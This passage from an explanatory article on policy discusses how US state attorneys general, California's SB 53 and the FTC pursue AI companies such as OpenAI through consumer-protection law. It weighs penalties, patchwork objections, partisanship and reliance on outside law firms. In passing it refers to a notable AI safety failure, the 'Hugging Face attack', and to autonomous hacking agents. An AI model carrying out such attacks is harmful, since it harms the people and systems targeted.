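OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face attack met neither definition. If a court agreed, California's AI safety law would not have required a report of one of the best-known AI safety failures to date. This may be another reason why Bonta relied on older laws in November. The penalties are also small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, so it would take 18,000 violations to match Meta's $18 billion settlement. The act provides for penalties but not for an order halting a release, so a rich company could treat the penalties as a business expense.

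Still, SB 53 makes the other tools more effective because it requires a company to describe its safety procedures and forbids it to lie about them. A consumer lawyer in Iowa can then compare the description with what happened.

### Whether state officials should do this work

The practical case for attorneys general is that they can act now. Law360's *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* describes officials of both parties stepping in as the White House took a light touch on AI regulation. When Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, sued OpenAI, he said "We are not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation. Prosecutors can use existing laws against deception even if no legislator predicted autonomous hacking agents.

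Having many enforcers also makes a company less likely to avoid enforcement by winning over one official. California's attorney general might hesitate to offend a company that employs thousands of people in San Francisco, but Nebraska's has much less reason to.

Companies object that they would face a patchwork of state rules. ConsumerAffairs reported that tech advocates argue 50 sets of rules would handicap American firms against foreign rivals, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying it wanted policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". The patchwork objection is fairly weak for ordinary consumer law, because no state permits a company to lie about its product, and one honest account of a model's safety would satisfy all of them.

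The objection is much stronger against what some states are now asking courts to order. According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), citing Reuters, the October plaintiffs want OpenAI barred from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Researchers have no agreed test for that, so neither OpenAI nor a judge could easily tell whether the company had complied. A company also can't train one model for Kansas and another for everyone else. If a single state court granted the order and it survived appeal, that court would set policy for all of OpenAI's users. A restriction on self-improving AI may well be wise, but it is an odd remedy for misleading consumers in one state.

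Elections also complicate state oversight of AI companies. All 15 signatories of the August letter were Republicans, according to State AG Report's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency*. So were seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October, 20 days before an election in which several of their offices were on the ballot. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) contrasts this with the 42 attorneys general who took action against Meta in 2023. The effort looked less partisan in November, when Democrats in California and Oregon filed their own suits. Still, elections let voters remove an attorney general who neglects AI safety.

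The shortage of technical staff is harder to address. PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues* reports that at least six states had earlier used outside law firms in cases against technology companies. For its own chatbot suit, Kentucky hired a firm that had helped lead the opioid and social media litigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Such firms give a small office the capacity to fight a very rich defendant and can hire expert witnesses. But plaintiffs' firms commonly take a share of the money recovered, which gives them more reason to pursue damages than to spend years checking how a laboratory isolates its test systems.

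The federal government is for now using the same kind of law. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the national ban on deceptive practices, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. A federal case would avoid a state-by-state patchwork, but the commission would still have to show that a company had deceived people or treated them unfairly, and it couldn't refuse permission to release a model.
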